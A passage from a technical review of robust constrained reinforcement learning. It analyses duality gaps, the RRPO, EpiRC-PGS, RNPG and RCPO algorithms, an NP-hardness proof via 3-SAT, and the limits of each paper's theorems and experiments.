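The best safe stationary policy asks with probability 0.421 and returns 1.727. The dual optimum is 1.755, at a multiplier of 27/11, or about 2.45. The gap is 0.027, or 1.6% of the return, so strong duality can fail, as the theorem states. If p lay between 0.45 and 0.55 instead, the gap at the same floor would be only 0.003. The example does not bound the gap in larger problems.

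The problem is worse than the size of the gap suggests, because no multiplier gives the middle row the best score. Below 2.45, the machine that never asks scores best, and above 2.45, the machine that always asks does. Choosing the best policy at a given multiplier therefore produces either a machine that never gets serviced or one that earns 16% less than it safely could. Small gradient steps don't obviously help, because at λ = 2.45 the combined score is lowest at a probability of about 0.45, so a step uphill from 0.421 leads away from the safe optimum. Ma and colleagues caution, however, that a gap alone doesn't rule out a primal-dual algorithm that converges to the right policy.

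### Drawing a policy at the start

An agent can recover the missing return by choosing its policy at random before each run and keeping it for the whole run. It never asks for service with probability 0.55 and always asks with probability 0.45. Its average worst-case service is 0.45 × 0.222 = 0.1, which meets the floor. Its average worst-case return is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 1.455 = 1.755, the same as the dual optimum.

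A stationary policy can't match the lottery in both service and return. To match its service when p = 0.75, the policy has to ask with probability 0.421, but to match its return when p = 0.25, it can ask with probability at most 0.373. If there were only one known kernel, the same probability would match both.

But the lottery has the same safety drawback as the courier robot's mixture of routes, since the constraint holds only on average over the draw. In 55% of runs the machine never gets any service, and the agent knows this from the start. This is worse than the usual weakness of cumulative safety, where a run may turn out badly by chance.

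This lottery is the kind of policy for which Zhang and colleagues prove strong duality. The proof is short because the average of the members' worst-case values is linear in the mixing probabilities, which makes the problem convex. Their result doesn't contradict the counterexample, because the two papers optimize over different policies. Ma and colleagues object that the lottery redefines the problem, since the classical definition of a constrained MDP allows any stationary random policy but no draw at the start.

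Zhang and colleagues find the mixture by running the usual Lagrangian loop and then drawing uniformly from the policies of all rounds. In the machine example, the multiplier would stay around 2.45, and the best policy would be "never ask" in roughly 55% of the rounds. Bringing the estimated gap below ω takes on the order of 1/ω² rounds.

The difficult part is picking the best policy for each multiplier. Zhang and colleagues can do this efficiently only for contamination sets with a fail state, an absorbing state in which all rewards are zero and all constraints are violated. The fail state is the worst next state for the return and for every constraint, so the robust problem becomes an ordinary one with a smaller discount factor, γ(1 − β), where β is the contamination level. But the return and constraints then share one worst-case kernel, the same for every policy, so the conflict that causes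 the gap disappears. In this case, an ordinary random stationary policy should do as well as the lottery.

They tested the method on a simulated racing car that had to limit slow driving and driving at the edge of the track. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.90, which corresponds to about 5% contamination, kept the constraints satisfied over a wider range of changes in engine power, inertia and braking. The results are averages over three random seeds and describe the mixture of 25 policies, so they don't show whether each individual policy was safe.

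An agent can also recover some of the lost return without a lottery if its actions can depend on the time step. Suppose it carries on for one step and then asks for service whenever it can. This policy guarantees service of 0.111 and a return of 1.727, while the best stationary policy with that much service returns 1.700. The gap in the counterexample is therefore partly a result of restricting the agent to stationary policies, which doesn't lower the best achievable return in a CMDP. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger state space might make the general problem tractable. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) takes a similar approach. Its value functions depend on a second variable besides the state, and it proves bounds on both the constraint violation and the lost return.

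### Optimizing without a multiplier

Ma and colleagues' own answer is to drop the multiplier. Their algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), builds on CRPO, a method for ordinary CMDPs that Xu, Liang and Lan published in 2021. CRPO improves the return while all constraints hold and switches to improving a constraint when one fails. Near the boundary it can oscillate, and it keeps no record of the best safe policy it has found. RRPO adds such a record by treating the return as one more constraint, with a floor d₀ that changes during training. In each round it computes the worst-case value of the return and of every constraint, and then one of three cases applies:

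1. If every constraint holds and the return is at least d₀, all within a tolerance δ, the algorithm stores the policy and sets d₀ to its return.
2. If a constraint falls short by more than δ, the algorithm improves the policy on that constraint alone.
3. If only the return falls short of d₀ by more than δ, the algorithm improves the policy on the return.

An improvement step multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its estimated worst-case value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Because the algorithm never adds return and constraint together, it isn't limited to the ends of the curve. In the machine example, it would raise the probability of asking until service reached the floor, then lower it to regain return, keeping it near 0.421.

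This assumes that the algorithm keeps improving the return once a policy is safe, but the printed pseudocode has no such step for a policy that passes the test. If we followed the pseudocode literally, the first safe policy would go through every later round unchanged. The convergence proof includes progress on the return in those rounds, so the step is probably missing only from the listing.

The main theorem compares the output with the best safe policy. After T rounds, the expected shortfall in return is at most

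(terms that shrink like 1/√T) + 4ℓc/(1 − γ)².

Here c is the diameter of the uncertainty set (the largest total-variation distance between two of its kernels at any state and action), and ℓ measures how sensitive the visit frequencies are to a change in the kernel. The tolerance δ must exceed the same sum, so the second term, which more training does not reduce, also limits the safety guarantee.

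That term was missing from the first version. The proof compares two policies, each under its own worst-case kernel, using the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. The original proof replaced one kernel's visit frequencies with the other's using an inequality that fails when the advantage is negative. Ghosh and Kitamura commented on the manuscript on OpenReview, a public review site, and Ma and colleagues thank them for helping to correct a technical error. The repaired proof bounds the difference between the two sets of frequencies, which introduces the diameter.

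The corrected result is much weaker. In the machine example, c is 0.5 and ℓ is about 0.4, so the residual term is about 3.2. No policy there can return more than 2, and the floor on service is 0.1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, returns are at most 100 and the residual is 40,000 × ℓc. Even with ℓ = 1, the bound is informative only if c is below 0.0025. Ma and colleagues note that CRPO, which ignores uncertainty, should have a bound of the same form. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that robust training is better than nominal training.

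Within these limits, RRPO needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to come within ε of its residual error, and about 1/ε⁴ samples if each robust evaluation takes 1/ε² samples. A method by Kitamura and colleagues needs 1/ε⁴ rounds but has no residual error. The proof for RRPO also assumes that every policy visits every state with some minimum probability under its worst-case kernel. This assumption fails in the paper's own example unless the starting state is random, because a policy that never requests service never reaches s₁.

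### Tests on a grid, a car and a simulated runner

The first experiment used a 4 × 6 grid with a short path to the target past dangerous blocks and a longer, safer path. Entering a block or leaving the grid incurred a cost of 1, and the discounted cost had to stay below 0.2. Moves always succeeded in training, but in the test the agent slipped with probability 0.2. RRPO learned the long path, while CRPO learned the short one, which risks breaking the cost limit when the agent slips.

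Mountain Car is a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Each step at a speed above 0.06 incurred a cost of 1, and the cost limit was 4. Both algorithms found a safe policy under the normal gravity setting of 0.0025. When the researchers raised gravity to 0.003, RRPO incurred much less cost than the other algorithm.

That is encouraging, but the theory doesn't explain it. The uncertainty set was a ball of radius 0.0002 around the nominal probabilities, so in the worst case about 0.014% of the probability moves from one next state to another. Mountain Car is deterministic, so a change in gravity moves all of the probability to a different next state, which puts the test far outside the set. The researchers chose the radius by hand from five candidates. Larger values made the policy too conservative, and smaller ones made it behave like the non-robust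 policy. The radius therefore controlled how cautious the policy was and did not describe what the designer believed about gravity.

The third test, on HalfCheetah, is the only one that compares RRPO with a robust multiplier method. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for speed, and the constraint limited the energy of its movements. Robust training without a constraint gave the highest reward but exceeded the energy limit. Among policies within the limit, RRPO earned more than the primal-dual method of Wang and colleagues. The duality gap may have contributed, but the experiment can't separate its effect from those of neural networks, learning rates and the multiplier's starting value, and each algorithm ran only three times. The last comparison was with a version of CRPO that used robust values instead of ordinary ones. The reward of the policies it returned varied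 much more than RRPO's, mainly because CRPO returns a random policy from its training history, while RRPO returns the best safe policy it has stored, which would help just as much in a problem with no duality gap.

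## The epigraph method and the proof that the problem is hard

RRPO's guarantee allows for an error that more training cannot remove. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) wrongly claimed that their algorithm could get as close as desired to the best safe policy, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially as the required precision increases. The current version of the paper opens with an erratum that withdraws this claim and cites a 2026 proof that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard, even with (s, a)-rectangular uncertainty. The erratum does not change the paper's criticism of Lagrangian methods or its reformulation of the problem.

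### Gradients that cancel

The criticism concerns the step in which a Lagrangian method fixes the multiplier λ and improves the policy. Because Kitamura and colleagues treat the objective as a cost, this step minimizes the worst-case objective cost plus λ times the amount by which the worst-case constraint cost exceeds its limit. In a CMDP, this minimization is an ordinary MDP problem, and policy gradients reach the minimum. In an RCMDP, each term has its own worst-case kernel, and the two gradients can cancel before the policy reaches the minimum.

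The example has two kernels and two actions. One policy always takes the first action and the other always takes the second. For both policies, the first kernel gives the highest objective cost and the second kernel gives the highest constraint cost. If an agent that always takes the second action shifts a little probability to the first, the objective cost falls under the first kernel and the constraint cost rises under the second. With λ = 1 the two changes cancel in every state, so gradient descent stays at this policy, although always taking the first action would have a lower combined cost. A slight change to the example makes every nearby policy strictly worse, so the policy that always takes the second action becomes a local minimum, and gradient steps from nearby policies move toward it.

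For every discount factor γ, the theorem behind the example gives a problem with a local minimum whose combined cost exceeds the best by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.99, this bound is about 18.6, while a single discounted cost can be at most 100. For a suitable cost limit, such a local minimum exists at the multiplier that solves the dual problem. This difficulty is separate from the duality gap, because policy gradients may fail to find the best policy for the right multiplier even when that multiplier is known and the policy would solve the original problem.

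The machine from the last section shows a milder form of the same trap, because its combined score is lower between the extremes of never and always asking for service. With a multiplier of 2.2, a gradient method that starts at "always ask" stays there with a score of 1.723, although never asking scores 1.780.

### A target for the objective

The epigraph form, a standard device in constrained optimization, turns the objective into one more constraint. Let J₀(π) be the worst-case objective cost, and let J₁(π), …, J_N(π) be the worst-case constraint costs with limits b₁, …, b_N. The designer picks a target b₀ for the objective and looks for the policy with the smallest maximum excess:

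Δ(b₀) = min over π of max{ J₀(π) − b₀, J₁(π) − b₁, …, J_N(π) − b_N }.

Some policy meets the target and every limit exactly when Δ(b₀) is zero or negative. The lowest target with Δ(b₀) ≤ 0 is the optimal value of the original problem, and a policy that attains the minimum at that target is an optimal safe policy. This equivalence does not depend on strong duality.

The algorithm, EpiRC-PGS, has two loops:

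1. The outer loop is a bisection search. It tries the target halfway between the lowest and highest values still possible, then discards the half that the sign of Δ rules out.
2. The inner loop estimates Δ for the current target. At each step it computes every worst-case cost, finds the one with the largest excess and moves the policy along the gradient of that cost alone. It then adjusts the result so that the action probabilities are valid, and at the end it returns the best policy it has visited.

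The machine has a return to maximize, so the inner loop minimizes the larger of two shortfalls, one in return and one in service. The outer loop first tries a return of 1, halfway between 0 and the maximum of 2. That target is achievable, and so is 1.5. At 1.75 every policy falls short by at least 0.0065 in return or in service, so the outer loop tries 1.625 next. After ten rounds it has narrowed the best return to an interval 0.002 wide that contains the true value, 1.727. The corresponding policy asks for service with probability 0.421, which is the safe optimum that no multiplier singles out. The inner problem is easy here because asking more often always reduces the return and increases the service, so the larger shortfall has only one minimum.

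Kitamura and colleagues claimed that the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ robust evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, to find a policy that is within ε of the optimum and exceeds no limit by more than ε. Even if the bound had been correct, it would have been far too large to be a practical running time, because for a finite uncertainty set it also grows with the fourteenth power of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10²⁸ at γ = 0.99.

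The experiments used small random problems with five constraints, and the results are averages over ten runs. The uncertainty set was five kernels in the first setting, a KL set in the second and a single known kernel in the third. EpiRC-PGS found a safe policy with a low objective cost in all three. A multiplier method failed to find a safe policy with the KL set, and averaging its policies failed with the five kernels. That averaging took the mean of the policies' action probabilities. The lottery of Zhang and colleagues instead draws one policy at the start and keeps it, so the failure is not evidence against the lottery. In the third setting, where linear programming gives the exact optimum, EpiRC-PGS came close to it. The erratum does not affect these measurements, but they are now evidence for a heuristic rather than an illustration of a theorem.

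### The false identity

The guarantee holds only if the inner loop finds a policy with the smallest maximum excess, not just one where the gradient steps stall. Kitamura and colleagues claimed that the steps can stall only at policies that achieve this minimum, provided that the starting distribution gives every state some probability.

Where a single cost under a single kernel has the largest excess, a known property of ordinary MDPs supports the claim, because a policy that no gradient direction improves is optimal. Where several costs or kernels tie, the maximum has a kink, and a method can stall if some weighted average of the tied gradients is zero. The proof therefore had to extend the property from the individual gradients to all their averages. It did so with the identity

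min over y in Y of max over x in X of xy = min over y in conv(Y) of max over x in X of xy,

where conv(Y) contains all weighted averages of the members of Y. For policies, y is a gradient, x is a change of policy and xy is an inner product.

The erratum refutes the identity with the sets Y = {−1, 1} and X = [−1, 1]. On the left, y is either −1 or 1, and the best x equals y. The product xy is then 1, so the left side is 1. On the right, y may be any number between −1 and 1. Choosing y = 0 makes the product 0 for every x, so the right side is 0.

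Each tied gradient changes the policy in a way that lowers its own cost, but the two changes are opposite, and their average improves neither cost. The cancellation that the epigraph form was meant to avoid therefore returns at ties. Following one gradient at a time does not prevent it, because near a tie a step along one gradient can make the other term the largest, and the next step then undoes the first.

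*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the flawed proof can't be replaced by a valid one, by giving a counterexample that needs no constraint. The counterexample also refutes a 2023 theorem by Qiuhao Wang, Ho and Petrik. The 2024 paper had reported an error in that theorem's proof and claimed to fix it.

The counterexample amounts to two rooms and a gate, where each passage through the gate incurs a cost of 1. Under the first kernel, action A moves the agent from room 2 to room 1 and keeps it there. Action B moves it from room 1 through the gate to room 2, then keeps it there at no further cost. Under the second kernel, the rooms swap roles. The agent starts in each room with probability 0.45 and at the gate with probability 0.1, and γ = 0.9.

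An agent that always takes A incurs a cost only if it starts at the gate, so its expected cost is 0.1. An agent that always takes B also incurs a cost if it starts in the wrong room, so its worst-case cost is 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.505. If the second agent occasionally takes A in room 1, it postpones the cost under the first kernel. Under the second kernel, B would have kept it in room 1 at no cost, but A moves it to room 2, and B then sends it back through the gate. This harm outweighs the benefit under the first kernel.

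| Probability of A in both rooms | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.10 |

The paper does not give the three middle values, but they follow from its transitions. A gradient method that starts at the top of the table would have to pass through higher values to reach the bottom. Kitamura and colleagues prove that with a small enough step size, the method never moves more than three step sizes from "always B".

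### From a logic puzzle to a safe policy

A better search method might escape such a trap, but the hardness result of Kitamura and colleagues applies to every algorithm. They show that an efficient method for finding near-optimal policies in RCMDPs would also give an efficient method for solving 3-SAT, a logic problem for which none is known.

A 3-SAT puzzle has variables, each of which can be true or false, and clauses. Each clause specifies a value for each of three variables, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three has its specified value. Solving the puzzle means deciding whether some assignment of values to the variables satisfies every clause.

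The proof turns the puzzle into an RCMDP. From the initial state, the adversary sends the agent to one of the clauses. This is the only uncertain transition, so the uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular. At the clause, the agent picks one of the clause's three variables and moves to that variable's state, where it stays forever and answers "true" or "false" at every step.

There is one constraint per clause. The constraint for a given clause charges 1/(2 − γ) for the step at the clause itself. At the clause's variables it charges the same amount for every answer that the clause wants and 1 for every other answer. It charges nothing elsewhere. Going straight to the clause makes the charges start one step earlier, and the amounts are such that this is always the worst case for that constraint. Each constraint therefore tests its own clause. With the limit set to the cost of giving only wanted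 answers,

b = γ / ((2 − γ)(1 − γ)),

a policy meets all the constraints exactly when every clause leads the agent to a variable that it answers as the clause wants. The policy sees only the current state, so it must answer a variable the same way whichever clause it came from. A safe policy is then a solution to the puzzle, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

If the puzzle has no solution, every policy exceeds at least one limit by γ²/(2(2 − γ)) or more. At γ = 0.9, the limit is 8.18 and the overshoot is at least 0.368. Therefore, an algorithm would solve the puzzle if, whenever a safe policy exists, it reliably found a policy that exceeds no limit by more than 0.36.

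In the first section, evaluating even a single policy was NP-hard because the set was not rectangular. In the new construction, an efficient program can compute every worst-case cost and its gradient exactly, but finding the policy is still hard. It remains hard even when the multipliers are fixed. For the problem built from the puzzle, the policy with the lowest combined cost is the assignment that satisfies the clauses with the greatest total weight, and finding that assignment is a well-known NP-hard problem.

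Several features of the proof limit its reach:

- **Many constraints.** The number of constraints grows with the number of clauses. The proof does not cover problems with one constraint or a small fixed number, which include most of the experiments described so far.
- **No memory.** An agent that remembered which clause it came from could give each clause the answer it wants, and the puzzle would disappear. In a robust MDP without constraints, the restriction to memoryless policies costs nothing under (s, a)-rectangularity, because, as Grand-Clément shows, some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic. With constraints it can matter a great deal.
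- **High precision.** At γ = 0.99 the limit is 98.0 and the unavoidable overshoot is only 0.485, about 0.5% of the limit. The proof does not rule out an efficient algorithm with a looser tolerance.

The problem is still hard when the starting distribution covers every state, which was the condition in the withdrawn theorem. Kitamura and colleagues note that mixing a little of the uniform distribution into the starting distribution leaves the problem hard at a slightly smaller tolerance.

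### RNPG and its assumptions

Ganguly and colleagues published a faster successor to EpiRC-PGS in 2025, before the hardness proof. Their algorithm, Robust Natural Policy Gradient (RNPG), drops the bisection and solves a single problem:

minimize over π the maximum of J₀(π)/λ and the largest Jₙ(π) − bₙ.

Here λ is a fixed scaling factor, not a multiplier that training adjusts. If λ is large, the first term is small, so any substantial violation dominates the maximum and the algorithm reduces that violation. Once the violations are gone, it reduces the objective cost. The largest possible discounted cost is H = 1/(1 − γ). If λ = 2H/ε, the best policy for this problem exceeds no limit by more than ε, and its objective cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

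If the designer knows that the optimal policy stays inside every limit by a margin ξ, the algorithm can add ξ to each violation term. Ganguly and colleagues claim that it then finds a policy that violates no limit and is within ε of the optimum after on the order of 1/(ε²ξ²) rounds. Without a known margin, they claim that the policy exceeds any limit by at most ε after about 1/ε⁴ rounds.

They also report large savings in time. The table gives seconds per run.

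| Task | RNPG | EpiRC-PGS, γ = 0.9 | EpiRC-PGS, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| River swim | 48.6 | 190.5 | 290.2 |
| Random MDP | 78.4 | 290.2 | 453.1 |
| Frozen lake | 160.3 | 453.7 | 620.1 |
| Garbage collection | 177.1 | 344.9 | 489.5 |

RNPG was about two to four times as fast as EpiRC-PGS at γ = 0.9. The larger ratios at γ = 0.995 are harder to interpret because the comparison lists only one RNPG time per task, without its discount factor. In the river task, a swimmer moves between six islands, and the water becomes more dangerous downstream. RNPG was the only method compared on this task that found a safe policy. On the random MDP, it was safe and earned more reward than EpiRC-PGS.

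In the timed runs, EpiRC-PGS had ten targets with 100 inner steps each, whereas its inventors had used 1,000 or 10,000. The short inner loop may partly explain its poorer policies. Ganguly and colleagues also go too far in objecting that bisection works only with perfect estimates. The 2024 paper proves that bounded errors in the evaluation and the inner loop add at most twice their sum to the final error. This result assumes that the inner loop works, and the erratum does not withdraw it.

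RNPG minimizes a maximum over several costs and kernels, just like the inner loop of EpiRC-PGS, but its guarantee can hold despite the hardness result because its proof relies on two assumptions that the hard problems violate. The proof needs these assumptions to compare the current policy directly with the best one, using only the cost and kernel that are worst for the current policy. It does not use the false identity.

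One is a limit on the uncertainty. For some β below 1, every kernel p in the set must satisfy

γ p(s′ | s, a) ≤ β p₀(s′ | s, a),

where p₀ is the nominal kernel. Ganguly and colleagues explain this as a requirement that the nominal model give some probability to every outcome that the other models allow. The condition is much stricter than that. At γ = 0.99 no probability may exceed its nominal value by more than about 1%, and at γ = 0.9 by more than about 11%. The first section's example, where the chance of a costly outcome rises from 0.1 to 0.2, satisfies the condition only if γ is below 0.5. In the 3-SAT construction the adversary can send the agent to any clause with certainty, so at γ = 0.9 each clause would need a nominal probability above 0.9, which is impossible with two or more clauses. The experiments did not enforce the condition.

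The other assumption is that a single policy minimizes the maximum from every starting state. Robust MDPs with one objective and a rectangular uncertainty set have such policies, but constraints can create conflicts between states. In the 3-SAT construction, suppose one clause is satisfied when a variable is true and another when it is false. An agent that starts at that variable minimizes the larger of the two costs by answering "true" half the time, but an agent that starts at the beginning has to commit to one answer to satisfy the clauses.

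One step in the proof seems to need an even stronger assumption. For the cost that is largest at the start, it requires the best policy to have a lower value than the current policy from every later state. The existing assumption covers only the largest cost from each state, which may be a different cost. For example, a policy with costs 3 and 3 has a smaller maximum than one with costs 5 and 1, but its second cost is higher.

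The known margin ξ also restricts the stronger theorem. An optimal policy usually reaches at least one limit exactly, and the machine's optimal policy provides exactly the required service of 0.1. If the optimum lay strictly inside every limit, then with a rectangular set and a starting distribution that covers every state, removing the constraints would not improve the best return, because every local optimum of such a robust MDP is global. The proof still works if we compare RNPG with the best policy that keeps the margin. For the machine, a margin of 0.02 means guaranteeing service of 0.12, which lowers the best return from 1.727 to 1.679.

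RNPG's theorems apply to a narrower class of problems, so the hardness result does not refute them. But it does mean they cannot provide an efficient solution to RCMDPs in general unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Arnob Ghosh co-wrote both papers, and the hardness paper does not discuss RNPG. Neither paper settles whether small uncertainty alone, without a policy that is best from every state, would make the problem tractable.

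The experiments depend less on these assumptions, but their guarantee is weaker. Ganguly and colleagues used λ = 50 on every task and did not assume a known margin. With this value, their formula limits the best policy's overshoot to 0.4 at γ = 0.9 and to 4 at γ = 0.99. The policies they report had less overshoot than the formula allows.

### What remains possible

Robust policy evaluation is still efficient for rectangular sets, and for a small finite set a program can evaluate the policy under every kernel. A designer can therefore check whether a policy produced by any method is safe over the whole set.

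With one constraint and a rectangular set, it is also easy to check whether a safe policy exists. The designer ignores the objective and uses robust dynamic programming to find the policy with the lowest worst-case constraint cost. If that policy exceeds the limit, no safe policy exists. Otherwise, the designer can start from that policy, though its return may be poor.

Gradient methods also keep their guarantees in some cases. Kitamura and colleagues prove that these methods don't get stuck in suboptimal local minima if each policy has a single worst-case kernel, even if several costs tie under it. The contamination sets with a fail state that Zhang and colleagues used meet this condition. The guarantee also holds for robust MDPs without constraints if the uncertainty set is (s, a)- or r-rectangular. Dynamic programming works for s-rectangular sets, but it is an open question whether gradient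 methods always reach the optimum.

Outside these cases, the hardness result still permits guarantees with a residual error, such as RRPO's, because that error can be larger than the tolerance at which the problem becomes hard. It also permits heuristics, such as running EpiRC-PGS or RNPG from several initial policies, evaluating each result robustly and keeping the safe policy with the highest return. To bound how much return the search may have missed, the designer can solve the problem without constraints, which is an ordinary robust MDP. No safe policy can have a higher worst-case return than this solution, but the bound may be loose. For the machine, the bound is 2, while the best safe stationary policy returns 1.727.

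## Policy updates with worst-case bounds in continuous control

Because finding a near-optimal safe policy is NP-hard in general, a designer may settle for the weaker guarantee that no single training update makes the policy much worse or much less safe. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) give such bounds for their algorithm, Robust Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO). RCPO extends trust-region methods, which limit how far each update can change the policy, to uncertain models. It can also handle state spaces too large for a table.

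### Why small changes are easier to predict

In a known model, replacing policy π with π′ changes the return by 1/(1−γ) times the average advantage over π of the actions π′ chooses. This average is over the states π′ visits, for which the agent has no data yet. Trust-region methods instead average over the states π visited, which is reasonable only if the two policies visit similar states.

They can drift apart quickly. If the new policy chooses differently in 1% of steps, the chance that it makes the same choices for 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, accounts for this drift with the bound

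R(π′) − R(π) ≥ 1/(1−γ) × average of [ advantage − (2γA/(1−γ)) × √(KL/2) ].

The average is over the old policy's states and the new policy's actions. KL is the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in a state, and A is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage in any state. The second term is a penalty for using the old policy's states instead of the new policy's, and it is zero when the policies are the same.

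Sun and colleagues show that the same bound holds for worst-case returns if we evaluate it under P′, the transition kernel that is worst for the new policy. The old policy's worst-case return cannot exceed its return under P′, so switching to the new policy raises the worst-case return by at least as much as it raises the return under P′.

P′ depends on a policy the algorithm has not found yet, so RCPO instead uses the kernel that is worst for the current policy. In the published version, Sun and colleagues state that this approximation matches the true change to first order. That is correct where the current policy has a single worst-case kernel, but it can fail where two kernels tie, as they do at speed 0.5 in the earlier robot example. If the algorithm treats the rough floor as the worst case there and raises the speed to 0.51, it predicts a gain of 0.06, but the worst-case return falls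 by 0.06 because the slippery floor is now worse. A smaller trust region reduces this loss but doesn't turn it into a gain.

### The two steps of RCPO

RCPO's constraint requires the worst-case utility to stay above a floor d. Each update has two steps:

1. **Improve the return.** The algorithm searches for the kernel that is worst for the current policy's return, by gradient descent on the kernel, and estimates advantages from runs under it. It then picks the policy with the highest average advantage whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ.
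2. **Restore the constraint.** The algorithm searches for the kernel that is worst for the utility and uses it to predict the utility of nearby policies. It then moves to the policy closest to the result of step 1 whose predicted utility is at least d.

CPO improves reward and enforces safety in a single optimization, which may have no solution if the current policy is unsafe and every safe policy lies outside the trust region. The second step of RCPO has no trust region, so it can usually find a solution. In large state spaces, RCPO represents the transition kernel with a limited number of parameters, for instance as a mixture of Gaussians whose means and variances depend on the state and action.

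Two formulas in the RCPO preprint need correction before implementation. The predicted utility in step 2 omits the factor 1/(1−γ) that should multiply the average advantage. The simplified update for neural networks has the wrong sign because it treats the constrained utility, which must stay high, as a cost that must stay low.

### What the bounds guarantee

If the current policy is safe, Sun and colleagues bound the next policy as follows:

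change in worst-case return ≥ −(M/(1−γ)) × (2L + 2γA/(1−γ)) × √(δ/2),

worst-case utility ≥ d − e − (M/(1−γ)) × (3L + 2γA′/(1−γ)) × √(δ/2).

- δ is the size of the trust region.
- A and A′ are the largest average advantages for return and utility.
- L = √n/(1−γ)², where n is the number of actions, limits how fast the advantages can change with the policy.
- M is the largest ratio between the frequencies with which the current policy visits a state under two kernels in the set. It is finite if every state is a possible starting state. If a robot can reach some state only on a slippery floor, M may be infinite.
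- e is the error in finding the worst-case kernel.

The first bound is described as a bound on "improvement", but its right-hand side is negative, so it limits how much return an update can lose. The proof discards the advantage term and relies only on the new policy being close to the old one, so the bound would hold even if step 1 looked for a nearby policy with a lower return. The same argument, applied to the utility, gives a slightly tighter version of the second bound without using the projection in step 2. Both bounds therefore follow from the update being small, and they would apply to many other algorithms.

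The bounds are informative only if the steps are extremely small. Suppose there are four actions, γ = 0.9 and the other terms have their most favourable values (M = 1 and A′ = e = 0). With δ = 0.01, the bound allows the utility to fall 424 below the floor, but no policy's utility can exceed 10. Limiting the violation to 0.1 would require a δ of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The action probabilities would then shift by less than 0.002 percentage points per update on average, so replacing one deterministic policy with another would take roughly 60,000 updates.

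For the same δ, the bound is a thousand times looser at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9, because L/(1−γ) grows with the third power of 1/(1−γ). With continuous actions, n and L are both infinite, so the theorem gives no information about most robot control tasks, even though the algorithm runs on them.

When the current policy is unsafe, step 2 has to move it further, and δ in the bounds is replaced by a larger number that grows with the shortfall in utility. The proofs also treat the KL divergence as symmetric, which is only approximately true for small changes.

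### Tests on small problems and one continuous task

Sun and colleagues tested RCPO on three problems with KL uncertainty sets, running each algorithm five times. They compared it with PCPO, which uses the same two steps but ignores model uncertainty, and with robust value iteration, which ignores the constraint.

| Problem | KL radius | Utility floor | RCPO | PCPO | Robust value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
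| Gambler betting on coin tosses | 0.1 | 2.5 | Met | Violated | Violated |
| Chain of 40 nodes | 0.15 | 6 | Met | Met | Met |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Met | Violated | Violated |

These sets are large. A KL radius of 0.1 lets the gambler's chance of heads fall from a nominal 60% to about 38%, which makes a favourable game unfavourable. RCPO nevertheless earned nearly as much as robust value iteration, whose worst-case return is an upper limit. On the chain, where an agent slips in the wrong direction 10% of the time, PCPO settled on a worse policy than the other two. On the frozen lake, RCPO was safer than PCPO and earned more. The results are plotted as curves, without a table of final values.

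The continuous task was Point Gather, in which a simulated agent earns reward for collecting green apples and must limit how much red fruit it collects. With Gaussian noise disturbing the environment, RCPO met the constraint and earned much more reward than CPO and PCPO. The bounds above cannot explain this result because the discount factor was 0.995 and the task has continuous actions.

None of the baselines combined a constraint with a robust method. The experiments show that robust training helps, but they don't show whether RCPO is better than the 2020 and 2022 methods that Sun and colleagues criticize for lacking guarantees.

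### A safe update and a good final policy

RCPO's two bounds limit the return loss and constraint violation in each update, but they do not imply convergence or a good final policy. An algorithm that starts from a safe policy and never changes it satisfies both bounds, even if that policy is useless. An algorithm could also lose a little return in every update, always within the bound, and end up with a much lower return than it started with.

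A guarantee for the final policy does not cover the policies tried during training, which may be unsafe. This is harmless if all the training takes place in a simulator, but a robot that learns while it works runs every intermediate policy in the real world, so limits on individual updates become important.

The 2025 successors mostly guarantee the final policy. Ma and colleagues' guarantee for RRPO comes within ε of the residual error described earlier only if the worst-case values are estimated to within (1−γ)²ε/12. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is about 0.000008, while returns can be as high as 100.

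RNPG assumes a robust policy evaluator, which Ganguly and colleagues require only to be accurate to within ε. For KL uncertainty sets, they can also compute worst-case values from samples of the nominal model, so they don't have to run the agent in an altered simulator, as RCPO does.

Trust-region bounds remain loose even without model uncertainty. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a "worst-case" bound on constraint violation for updates in a single model. Here "worst-case" refers to the error of the trust-region approximation. The bound grows with the square of 1/(1−γ), while RCPO's grows with the cube, so a longer horizon requires a smaller trust region. The Cantelli bound does not include errors in estimating advantages and costs from samples.

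### Averaging the worst models instead of finding the worst one

RCPO searches for two worst-case kernels in every update and then requires runs under them. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) avoids this search. Its method, RAMU, samples a few models from a probability distribution over models and gives more weight to those with high costs or low returns.

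For example, suppose that after some action, ten sampled models give these estimates of the remaining cost:

2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 8, 16.

| Way of combining the ten estimates | Cost |
|---|---|
| Average | 5.0 |
| Wang transform, η = 0.75 | 8.1 |
| Average of the worst two | 12.0 |
| Worst case | 16.0 |

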